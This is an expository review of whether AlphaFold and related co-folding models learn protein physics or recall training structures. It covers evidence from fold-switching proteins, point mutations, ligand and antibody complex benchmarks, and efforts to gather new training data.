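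Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold-switching proteins. OpenFold's training set contained both structures of all 92, so AlphaFold 2.3.1, the version they used, had probably trained on them too. About 85% of the pairs were probably in AlphaFold 3's training set. A method succeeded on a protein if it produced both folds. They calculated the TM-score for only the region that switches, because including the unchanged rest of the protein can hide a failure.

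| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, single chain, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where the server allowed them | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks chosen columns of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-Cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

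The combined figure is 35%, and reaching it took more than 280,000 predicted structures, or about 3,000 per protein. Another method had found evolutionary evidence for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds for 35 of those.

These failures alone do not refute the learned-energy hypothesis. AlphaFold was trained to output the one structure most likely to appear in the PDB, so even a network with perfect energies might produce only one fold. Its confidence scores are a more direct test. Chakravarty and colleagues used Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to rank the two experimental folds of each protein, and it picked the more stable one 50% of the time, no better than chance. Nearly 70% of AF-Cluster's most confident structures matched neither experimental fold, compared with about 30% of all its structures.

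Ranking two real folds is harder than rejecting a bad decoy, because their energies may be very close. One natural version of KaiB, a protein from the daily clock of some bacteria, spends 89% of its time in one fold and 11% in the other. By the free energy formula given earlier, the two folds differ by about 1.2 kcal/mol. A score could be useful for rejecting ordinary decoys and still be too coarse to rank these folds, though this coarseness is a weaker explanation for the wrong structures predicted with the most confidence.

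The team then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. They count one success, the relative of *E. coli* RfaH whose switching domain was closest in sequence to *E. coli*'s. The failures include Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature. Of AF-Cluster's 2,555 predictions for Sa1, 98.8% had one of the protein's folds and none had the other.

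The human protein BCCIPα has a sequence 80% identical to that of its sister protein, BCCIPβ, but its experimental structure is completely different. AlphaFold predicted the sister's structure for BCCIPα, as we would expect if it recalls structures. However, laboratories have solved BCCIPα's structure only with a partner attached, and alone the protein might look like its sister. Seven proteins, five of them relatives of RfaH, are also too few to establish a success rate.

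The strongest evidence for recall comes from RfaH. With a full alignment and a single pass through the network, AlphaFold 2 predicts the protein's tail as a sheet. As it feeds the predicted structure back through the network for further passes, the tail turns into helices, even though none of the alignments used along the way produces helices by itself. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute the change to a memorised structure. A learned energy function could also explain it, because the helices are the stable form in the complete, inactive protein, where the rest of the chain holds them in place.

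In the laboratory, RfaH's tail folds into a sheet when it is cut off from the rest of the protein. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold only the tail's sequence, with no alignment and a single pass, and all 25 predictions were helical. An accurate energy function should have favoured the sheet, whereas a network that had stored the helical tail from the complete protein would predict helices.

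### Does a clustered alignment reveal the second fold?

AF-Cluster did best of the individual methods in that test, but researchers disagree about why it works. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, starts from a puzzle about the protein KaiB. KaiB mostly has one fold during the day, and at night it takes another and binds a partner protein. The daytime fold is the stable one for the isolated protein from the bacterium *Thermosynechococcus elongatus*, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the night-time fold from the full alignment of related sequences. It predicts the daytime fold when given only the 50 closest relatives, and the night-time fold again when given the closest 100.

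The researchers concluded that different branches of the KaiB family favour different folds, and that in a full alignment the evidence for one fold masks the evidence for the other. AF-Cluster therefore groups the sequences by similarity and runs AlphaFold on each group. For KaiB, the most confident predictions came within 3 Å of the crystal structures of both folds. When the team instead drew 500 random sets of ten sequences, only one led to the daytime fold. MSA Transformer, a separate network trained on alignments, not structures, also found contacts from both folds in the clusters.

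AF-Cluster predicted that a little-studied KaiB from a related bacterium would favour the night-time fold. Nuclear magnetic resonance confirmed this, and the predicted structure was about 1.9 Å from the measured one. But both KaiB folds were already in the PDB, so the network could have picked the right one for the new sequence either from correlated mutations or from sequence features that it associated with a stored fold.

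Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health, which also ran the 92-protein study, argues that AlphaFold recalls stored folds. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* (2023) points out that some of the clusters contain ten sequences or fewer, whereas earlier work had needed hundreds to tens of thousands to detect correlated mutations for second folds. The preprint reports that AlphaFold can predict fold switching from single sequences, which contain no such correlations. *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2024) adds that AF-Cluster wrongly predicts fold switching in some KaiB relatives that have only one fold, and that random sampling did better than clustering, which the other side disputes.

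Wayment-Steele's team answered with a control that shuffles each column of the alignment separately. Columns 30 and 80 would each keep their mix of bulky and small residues, but a bulky residue in one would no longer tend to occur with a small one in the other. *AlphaInterp*, a 2026 study of AlphaFold 3, uses the same procedure to remove correlated mutations. According to Lee and Porter, 12 of the team's 345 clusters for RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2, gave a correct fold at least half the time, and shuffling made correct folds less frequent. The correlations in those 12 clusters therefore appear to affect the prediction.

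Lee and Porter reply that this "misses the point", because the question is whether AlphaFold can predict the second fold without having trained on it. They used CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained after withholding alternative structures. CFold produced 1,200 structures from the 12 clusters, and none matched an experimental fold. But it predicted one fold each of RfaH and Mad2 from their full alignments, so it can use correlated mutations when there are enough of them.

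CFold may have failed because the small clusters contain well below the roughly 30 sequences that AlphaFold 2 normally needs, so any network without other information would struggle with them. AlphaFold 2 succeeded with the same clusters, which suggests that it drew on information from training, as Lee and Porter argue. The correlations might still have helped it choose between folds it learned in training.

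Another of their results weakens the memorisation argument. CFold also predicts a helical bundle from the sequence of RfaH's isolated tail, although Lee and Porter report that its training set lacked RfaH's alternative fold. They cite this as proof that the network can produce helices without correlated mutations. But if a network can predict helices here without having trained on the helical form, AlphaFold 2's 25 helical predictions are weaker evidence that it memorised that form. Networks of this design may simply associate the tail's sequence with helices. The prediction is still wrong for the isolated tail, so it remains a problem for the learned-energy hypothesis.

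New ways of choosing sequences have not settled the matter. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (2025) introduced CF-random, which draws very small random samples from the alignment. The samples that led to second folds contained few correlated mutations unique to those folds. Separately, *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly enriched the alignment for sequences that favour one state, and credited its confident predictions to evolutionary signals. Success on shapes that AlphaFold 2 may have trained on fits either account.

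### Conformational change in AlphaFold 3

Many proteins move without changing fold. A hinge closes or one domain swings against another, while most residues keep the same neighbours. Lee and Porter explain that AlphaFold copes better with these movements than with fold switching because the same pair table can be consistent with both the open and the closed shape. Fold switching changes which residues are in contact, so it needs a different table. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative shapes withheld from its training, mostly small and moderate movements, and systematically struggled with large ones.

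AlphaFold 3 did poorly on the fold switchers, although researchers had expected it to produce more varied shapes because its diffusion module starts from different random noise each time. The module also works from the pair table, which may explain the result. If earlier blocks have already fixed one set of contacts in the table, different noise produces only variations on one fold.

AlphaFold 3 also repeats some of AlphaFold 2's mistakes on new shapes. Interleukin-18, an immune signalling protein, starts as a longer precursor whose structure differs substantially from that of the finished protein. Both versions predict the finished protein's structure, which was in the training set, for the precursor. Lee and Porter could not obtain the right structure with any AlphaFold-based sampling method, and they found nothing like the precursor's structure in the training data.

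Lee and Porter also describe a preprint by Clore and colleagues, now titled *AlphaFold reveals but sometimes distorts an organizational principle of protein folding* (2026), that examines what triggers the choice of fold. For some fold switchers, changing one to three residues flips the predictions of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 from one fold to the other. Real proteins can be that sensitive too, but the predicted flips do not always match experiments. The networks have apparently learned that certain residues go with a certain fold, but not all the conditions under which this holds.

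Recall can still be useful if a researcher guides it by choosing the input. For a variant of Sa1, AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of its two folds from the full alignment. When researchers replaced the alignment with a single related sequence that has the other fold, the network predicted that fold, which it had learned from its training set.

### Single mutations

Mutations also test the learned-energy hypothesis, because swapping one amino acid can destabilise a protein. But in an alignment of 5,000 sequences, a mutation in the target changes only one letter in one row, and the other 4,999 rows still reflect the family's usual fold. AlphaFold therefore tends to return nearly the same structure.

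Predicting the same fold after a mutation is often correct. Suppose a protein's folded state is 8 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, and a mutation reduces that difference by 3 kcal/mol. The remaining 5 kcal/mol still makes the folded state about 4,000 times as common, so researchers would find the same fold in the laboratory. If the folded state were only 2 kcal/mol more stable to begin with, the same mutation would leave the protein folded only about 16% of the time. AlphaFold's predicted structure would look the same in both cases, and only its confidence could differ.

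In most tests, AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, poorly predicts how mutations affect stability. Pak and colleagues reported in 2023 that the change in pLDDT after a single mutation had little or no correlation with the measured change in stability. Wayment-Steele and colleagues also write that AlphaFold 2 had not predicted the effects of point mutations with its default settings. A plausible reason is that a protein that fails to fold produces no crystal and so rarely enters the archive of structures used for training. The network therefore sees almost no examples of sequences that look like a known family but do not fold.

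Other studies find a usable signal of mutation effects in AlphaFold's models. In 2023, McBride and colleagues compared pairs of proteins that differ by one to three mutations. The small local distortions in AlphaFold's models correlated with those in the experimental structures and with changes in the proteins' function. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* cites a study that built AlphaFold models of normal and mutant proteins and calculated the energy of each with Rosetta's formula. The energy difference correlated with the change in melting temperature, but the physics in that study came from Rosetta.

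The decoy study also tested AlphaFold's confidence on every possible single mutation of β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. AlphaFold was given the normal structure as a template, and the study measured how far its confidence fell for each mutant. This drop had a correlation of 0.51 with the mutants' measured fitness, compared with 0.62 for Rosetta's calculated stabilities. AlphaFold had beaten Rosetta at ranking whole structures, so its score seems better suited to judging how well a sequence fits an overall shape than to judging the effect of one bad contact.

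The most striking success with mutations involves KaiB. Wayment-Steele and colleagues compared the clusters that gave the daytime fold with those that gave the night-time fold, and picked out the eight residues that differed most. They then ran AlphaFold 2 without an alignment on every combination of these changes. Three mutations were enough to switch the predicted fold. When they made the protein with those mutations, the share of molecules in the night-time fold rose from 11% to 86%, a shift in free energy of roughly 2.3 kcal/mol.

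The experiment confirmed the prediction, which required some information about which residues suit which fold. But this is only one protein, and the network had probably trained on both of its folds. Clore and colleagues' results show that similar predicted flips in other proteins can be wrong, so a predicted flip is a reason to do the experiment.

### What each hypothesis leaves unexplained

Recall alone cannot easily explain how AlphaFold ranks decoys of CASP proteins. AlphaFold generally could not predict those proteins' structures from their sequences, and there were no published structures to recall, yet its score identified the best decoys. Recall alone also doesn't explain AlphaFold's frequent success on designed proteins, which have no natural relatives. The network could do both by recalling small pieces and how they fit together, but that is hard to distinguish from a learned score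 for how well a sequence suits a shape.

The learned-energy hypothesis does not easily explain errors that physics should prevent. These include predicting a helical tail for RfaH, giving the precursor of interleukin-18 the finished protein's structure, and choosing the stable fold only about half the time. AlphaFold 2 also confidently predicts neatly coiled sheets for some repetitive sequences that have no fixed structure. Lee and Porter suggest that a misleading association between sequence and shape may cause this mistake. A study they cite found that AlphaFold 3 did not make it.

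*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) takes a position between learned physics and recall. LC8 is a protein that binds short stretches of other proteins, and AlphaFold's scores for these pairings correlated with measured binding strength. The researchers conclude that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but that it probably resembles the real one only near its minima, the shapes that proteins settle into. The correlation appeared only within one kind of binding at a time, and the scores looked random when different kinds were pooled.

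AlphaFold's training makes this position plausible. The loss compares each prediction with a solved structure, so it rewards a score that improves as a shape approaches that structure. No term in the loss measures how much more stable one fold of a protein is than another, or whether a mutant is less stable than the original. The network can therefore learn which changes lead into a valley of the energy surface without learning how deep that valley is compared with others. This would explain why AlphaFold ranks decoys around one native structure well but ranks two native folds of the same protein poorly. It would not by itself explain why confident predictions sometimes match no known fold.

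### The final structure and how the chain gets there

A model that predicts final structures perfectly need not describe folding, the sequence of events by which a loose chain reaches its shape. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures are steps in a calculation, and training never compares them with the states of a real folding protein. Chang and Perez nevertheless found some resemblance, according to Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*. They ran AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates and followed its structures through repeated passes. Parts of the proteins formed in an order consistent with laboratory measurements of folding and with earlier simulations.

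Mehta, an independent researcher, looked for the same kind of information by shrinking and slightly blurring the parameters of successive Evoformer blocks, then running the altered network with a small alignment. In ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, contacts broke in the order of stability established by experiments. Random noise of the same size produced broken chains, so the result depends on how the parameters were changed. But with Mehta's method, five versions of AlphaFold 2 all failed to recover KaiB's daytime fold, and each gave a different set of shapes for α-synuclein, a protein with no fixed structure. Mehta does not claim that the order in which contacts break in the model is an order in time.

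Comparing predictions with intermediates observed in the laboratory is a stricter test. PimA, an enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium, moves between two stable folds and two intermediate states. Chakravarty and colleagues searched about 1,400 AF-Cluster models of it and found both stable folds but neither intermediate. For RfaH, AlphaFold-Multimer confidently predicted a tail that was part helix and part sheet, which could be mistaken for an intermediate. In the real intermediate, however, the part predicted to be sheet tends towards helix.

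Molecular dynamics simulates how a protein moves over time, but fold switching usually takes seconds or longer, and the simulations in the 2011 folding study covered milliseconds. Lee and Porter report that researchers have used simulations to explore the route between two known folds, but have not yet used them to discover a second fold from first principles.

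## Predicting complexes, where solved examples are scarce

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug developers need the structure of the drug bound to the protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule that might bind to it. These models learn from the PDB, as AlphaFold 2 did, but the archive covers complexes much less thoroughly than single chains.

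### What the archive and the alignment leave out

AlphaFold 2 could draw on a nearly complete collection of single-domain structures, according to *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes*. No comparable collection exists for proteins bound to drugs, says Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, in Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026). Some natural ligands, such as ATP, which cells use as fuel, occur in the archive with many different proteins, but a typical drug-like molecule occurs with very few.

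Sequences cannot make up for this shortage as they did for unfamiliar folds. Two proteins that have long interacted may show correlated mutations where they touch, as residues within one chain do, but a newly synthesized small molecule has no sequence and no evolutionary relatives. The protein's alignment may show where its pocket is, since residues that matter for binding change little, but it cannot show how the new molecule is oriented there.

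Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes to attach to a foreign molecule (the antigen), pose a similar problem. An antibody binds its antigen with six flexible loops, and the one that usually makes the most contacts, called H3, is also the most varied. The immune system produces these loops within weeks, so the antibody and antigen have no long shared evolutionary history that would show up in an alignment.

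### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP. Positively charged residues in its pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers simultaneously replaced the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP, in three ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one that has opposite properties. For example, a small polar residue became a large one that avoids water.

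They gave each sequence to AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check that the ATP should leave its pocket, they also ran a form of molecular dynamics that measures the fraction of time a ligand stays there.

| CDK2's binding site | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | In the pocket, all four |
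| All glycine | 42% | In the pocket, all four |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Entirely in the pocket for two models, shifted but still near it for the others |
| Opposite properties | 0% | In the pocket, with little change |

The last two rows are clear failures, and in several of these predictions protein and ligand atoms overlapped. The glycine test is weaker evidence, because in simulation ATP still spent much of its time in the emptied pocket, where the protein's backbone held it.

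The models had mixed results when the team changed the ligand. The team added methyl groups one by one to a glucose molecule, which blocks its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. In simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group but only 6% with two. Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first methyl group, which was too early, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket after the last one was added. When the team replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand away once it had three positive charges. The other two models' predictions hardly changed.

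The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, but not on a second enzyme, MEK1, with its inhibitor. Even so, the three models that placed the inhibitor correctly in the unaltered MEK1 kept it in the same place through all three alterations. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand in its original position in 78% of the unaltered proteins and 42% to 52% of the altered ones.

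Masters and colleagues blame the inputs. Eleven mutations in a chain of about 300 residues, like a single mutation, leave the alignment and templates almost the same. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that some co-folding models depend on the alignment more than others. The training data probably contributes too, since the archive has almost no examples of ligands that fail to bind, just as it has few of proteins that fail to fold.

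Admittedly, no drug project replaces 11 residues of a pocket at once. Natural relatives of CDK2 have kept working pockets, so a model that relies on family resemblance will usually be right about them. The test matters more for real proteins whose ligands bind in a way that is unusual for the family.

One such case is a ligand that binds at an allosteric site, away from the protein's main pocket. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, by Walters, describes a test by Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca on 16 proteins for which the PDB has structures with a ligand in the main pocket and structures with a ligand at an allosteric site. The models often put the allosteric ligand in the main pocket. Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1 and found errors above 10 Å for most of the allosteric ligands, although these structures were probably in its training data.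 Most structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, which seems to bias the predictions toward it. When a second copy of the ligand was added, so that one could fill the main pocket, about half of the allosteric ligands ended up in roughly the right place.

### Success against similarity to the training data

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on having a similar solved example. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, which first appeared in a 2025 preprint, contains 2,600 complexes that the PDB released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and the similar model Protenix.

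The researchers compared each complex with the whole training set and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 100. The score is 100 times the product of two fractions: how much of the binding pocket a training complex shares, and how well the two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features. If a training complex shares 90% of the pocket and its ligand overlaps by 0.8, the score is 72. If it shares only 20% of the pocket, with the same ligand overlap, the score is 16. The researchers counted a prediction as successful if the ligand was within 2 Å of its measured position and the distances between ligand and protein were also accurate.

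All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters describes the decline as almost linear, and says that once similarity is below 80, success falls noticeably short of the 80–90% that most co-folding papers report. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports a success rate of only about 20% for the least familiar complexes, excluding ligands with many examples in the training data.

Most tests miss this because few new structures are unfamiliar. Three quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, the older test on which AlphaFold 3 scored about 81%. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists 2,073 of the complexes, and only 76 of them have a similarity below 20.

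Škrinjar and colleagues found that unfamiliar complexes are not inherently harder to predict. A conventional docking program, which uses physical formulas to fit a ligand into a fixed protein, did about equally well at every level of similarity when given the protein's measured shape with the ligand removed. The models mostly failed to place an unfamiliar ligand in a familiar pocket. More than 90% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had an accurate pocket, and even complexes with a similarity of 30 to 40 shared on average over 60% of their sequence with the closest training protein.

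As a simple copying method, the team built a model of each protein from its closest training complex, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted it slightly. For the more familiar complexes, this came surprisingly close to AlphaFold 3 when the ligand's position was the only criterion. That result is the clearest sign of memorisation in the study, because the method can only copy. But it had an advantage over AlphaFold 3, since it was told which training complex to use.

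The models placed common ligands, such as ATP-like molecules and amino acids, fairly well even in unfamiliar complexes. These ligands occur in many different pockets, so the models could learn how they bind in general. More PDB entries may not help the models generalize in this way to drugs. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, from almost two more years, but was no better on complexes equally similar to its training data. The new entries mainly made more of the test complexes familiar.

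A group review on PREreview criticised the preprint's loose limit on the quality of experimental structures and pointed out that DeepMind had used some structures from after the cut-off to choose the final version of AlphaFold 3. Such a leak would have raised AlphaFold 3's scores, so it does not explain the failures. Poor structures could explain them only if they were concentrated among the unfamiliar complexes, and then the docking program should have done poorly there too. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) notes that the similarity score describes the measured complex, not each pose a model generates. The score therefore cannot show whether a particular wrong answer copies a training example.

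Accuracy drops similarly for peptides, which are short protein chains. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, the co-folding models did much worse on complexes that did not overlap with their training data. The top-ranked prediction from the docking program HADDOCK was high-quality for 73.7% of these complexes, although the test did not require it to predict how proteins change shape on binding.

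### New ligands in a well-studied pocket

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reported a more favourable result from a drug project targeting Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands in Mac1's active site, 489 of them clear enough to use.

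AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, Boltz-2 53% and the docking program DOCK3.7 40%. The researchers found no meaningful link between accuracy and how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled the most similar one in the training data. Some predictions for ligands unlike any earlier one were accurate to within 1 Å.

This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses because the two studies measure novelty differently. Škrinjar and colleagues found that comparing chemical structures misses the similarity between ligands that lie in nearly the same way in the same pocket. Up to 326 Mac1 ligands were public before the training cut-offs, so many of the new complexes would probably count as familiar by the Runs N' Poses measure. The result is still useful to chemists, who often spend years on one pocket and want to know how the next variant of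 a molecule will lie in it. Walters calls this the optimistic reading of Runs N' Poses, but adds that many people in the field see new targets as the main effort.

AlphaFold 3 did less well when the protein had to change shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop moves about 8 Å to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It correctly predicted 4 of 19 smaller changes, in which the backbone flips at one residue, but also predicted the same flip for eight ligands that don't cause it.

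### Antibodies and repeated predictions

Researchers usually score a predicted contact between two proteins with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 counts as acceptable and one of at least 0.8 as high quality. In *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, Hitawala and Gray (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 on antibody complexes from after its training cut-off. They used one seed, a random starting point from which the model generates five structures, and kept the structure that AlphaFold 3 ranked highest. That structure was acceptable for 38.1% of the antibodies and high quality for 11.0%. AlphaFold-Multimer had produced almost no high-quality predictions.

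DeepMind had reported 60% acceptable predictions, but with 1,000 seeds, or 5,000 candidate structures per complex. The two tests used different complexes, so the number of seeds may not explain the whole gap. Among Hitawala and Gray's high-quality predictions, 96.9% had the H3 loop right to within 1.5 Å, but only 27.8% of the structures with such an accurate loop were of high quality overall. The model often gets the loop right but attaches the antibody to the wrong part of the antigen.

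Newer systems do better. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduces OpenDDE, an open model from Aureka AI Research, and compares it with others on 164 newly released antibody complexes:

| Model | Acceptable or better, top-ranked prediction |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9% |
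| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

The antibody results therefore support Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 is strong on complexes, though Protenix nearly matches it. The computational biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov told Callaway and Naddaf that the predictions were impressive but not all that surprising, because other models had made similar gains. OpenFold3 did poorly on antibodies. Its main advantage is access. Voss (2026) reports in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* that the model's code and parameters are open and that it covers proteins with drugs, antibodies, DNA and RNA.

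OpenDDE is still weak at choosing among its candidate structures. In the same test, it produced at least one acceptable prediction for 80.1% of the complexes but ranked an acceptable one first for only 66.4%. With hundreds of seeds, the share with a good candidate rose to nearly 90%, but the share whose top-ranked structure was of high quality rose only from about 35% to 38%. OpenDDE ranks candidates using only its own confidence, as AlphaFold 2 does when it picks one of its five predictions.

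### Isomorphic's drug design engine

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a proprietary drug design system. The company said it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, those with a similarity of 0 to 20. Dubach gives the rates as 50% and roughly 23%. On the 76 complexes that Polaris lists for this group, those rates would mean 38 successes against 17 or 18, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On 334 antibody complexes unlike the training data, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3.

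Isomorphic published a 27-page technical report that explains little about how the system works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, calls the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributes the gains to computing power, data and algorithms. Another executive says the data includes public structures, synthetic data and sources that the company tries to license. Isomorphic has also built versions that use different data, some for its partners in the drug industry.

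Outside researchers therefore disagree about what produced the improvement. AlQuraishi thinks the results on unfamiliar ligands point to a new method. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, notes that Isomorphic had tried to get access to companies' private structures. Nobody outside Isomorphic can judge their effect. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. OpenDDE's antibody results support Corso. Its developers came close to IsoDDE's level using predicted structures and laboratory structures from no later than September 2021.

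### Where more labels could come from

Drug companies have solved many complexes that they never published, and they also have records of molecules that failed to bind, which the PDB lacks. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest using this data through federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the parameters, so its structures stay private. A company can also give a trained model its own structures as inputs. Walters reports in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that Pearl, a co-folding model from the company Genesis, improved significantly when given related structures this way. Private archives are larger than any academic group could collect, but like the PDB they are fixed, and they reflect the companies' past projects.

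Developers can compute training examples whenever they need them. In one stage of OpenDDE's training, 62% of the examples were predicted structures, and its developers raised the share of laboratory structures again towards the end to restore precision. Programs can also dock ligands into pockets or simulate them, as BioEmu2's developers did for proteins in motion. Developers could therefore generate more of the complexes that the model gets wrong. But each label would be another model's prediction or the result of an approximate formula, so it could be wrong for the same complexes.

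New measurements avoid this problem. Oxford and the Diamond Light Source synchrotron founded OpenBind, which uses an £8 million government grant to produce structures and binding strengths for training AI, according to the University of Oxford (2026). The university reports that the first release covers a single protein, from the virus EV-A71, with X-ray structures of 699 compounds and binding strengths for 601 of them. That is a lot of data about one pocket, but Runs N' Poses suggests that models need training examples of each kind of ligand in many pockets. OpenBind plans to add many more targets. Voss describes another partnership, LIGAND-AI, that aims to build open datasets large enough to train models to propose binders for thousands of human proteins.

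OpenBind comes closest to supplying the examples a model lacks. Fergus Imrie of Oxford says in Diamond Light Source's announcement that its data will help AI guide future experiments. The laboratory could then test the compounds whose predictions are least certain. This is far slower than self-play, since OpenBind made only 800 measurements in seven months. Chemists must also be able to make each compound, and it must show up clearly in a crystal. Choosing compounds by the model's confidence would also miss errors made with high confidence, such as placing ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine.

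Laboratories can also test a model's own designs. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that attach to targets involved in cancer, and Callaway and Naddaf report that a high proportion worked when the team made them. If developers trained the next model on such results, including the failures, it would learn from designs that its predecessor had produced and experiments had scored. But a binding test shows only whether a design attaches to its target, so researchers would still have to solve the structure to find out where the atoms are.
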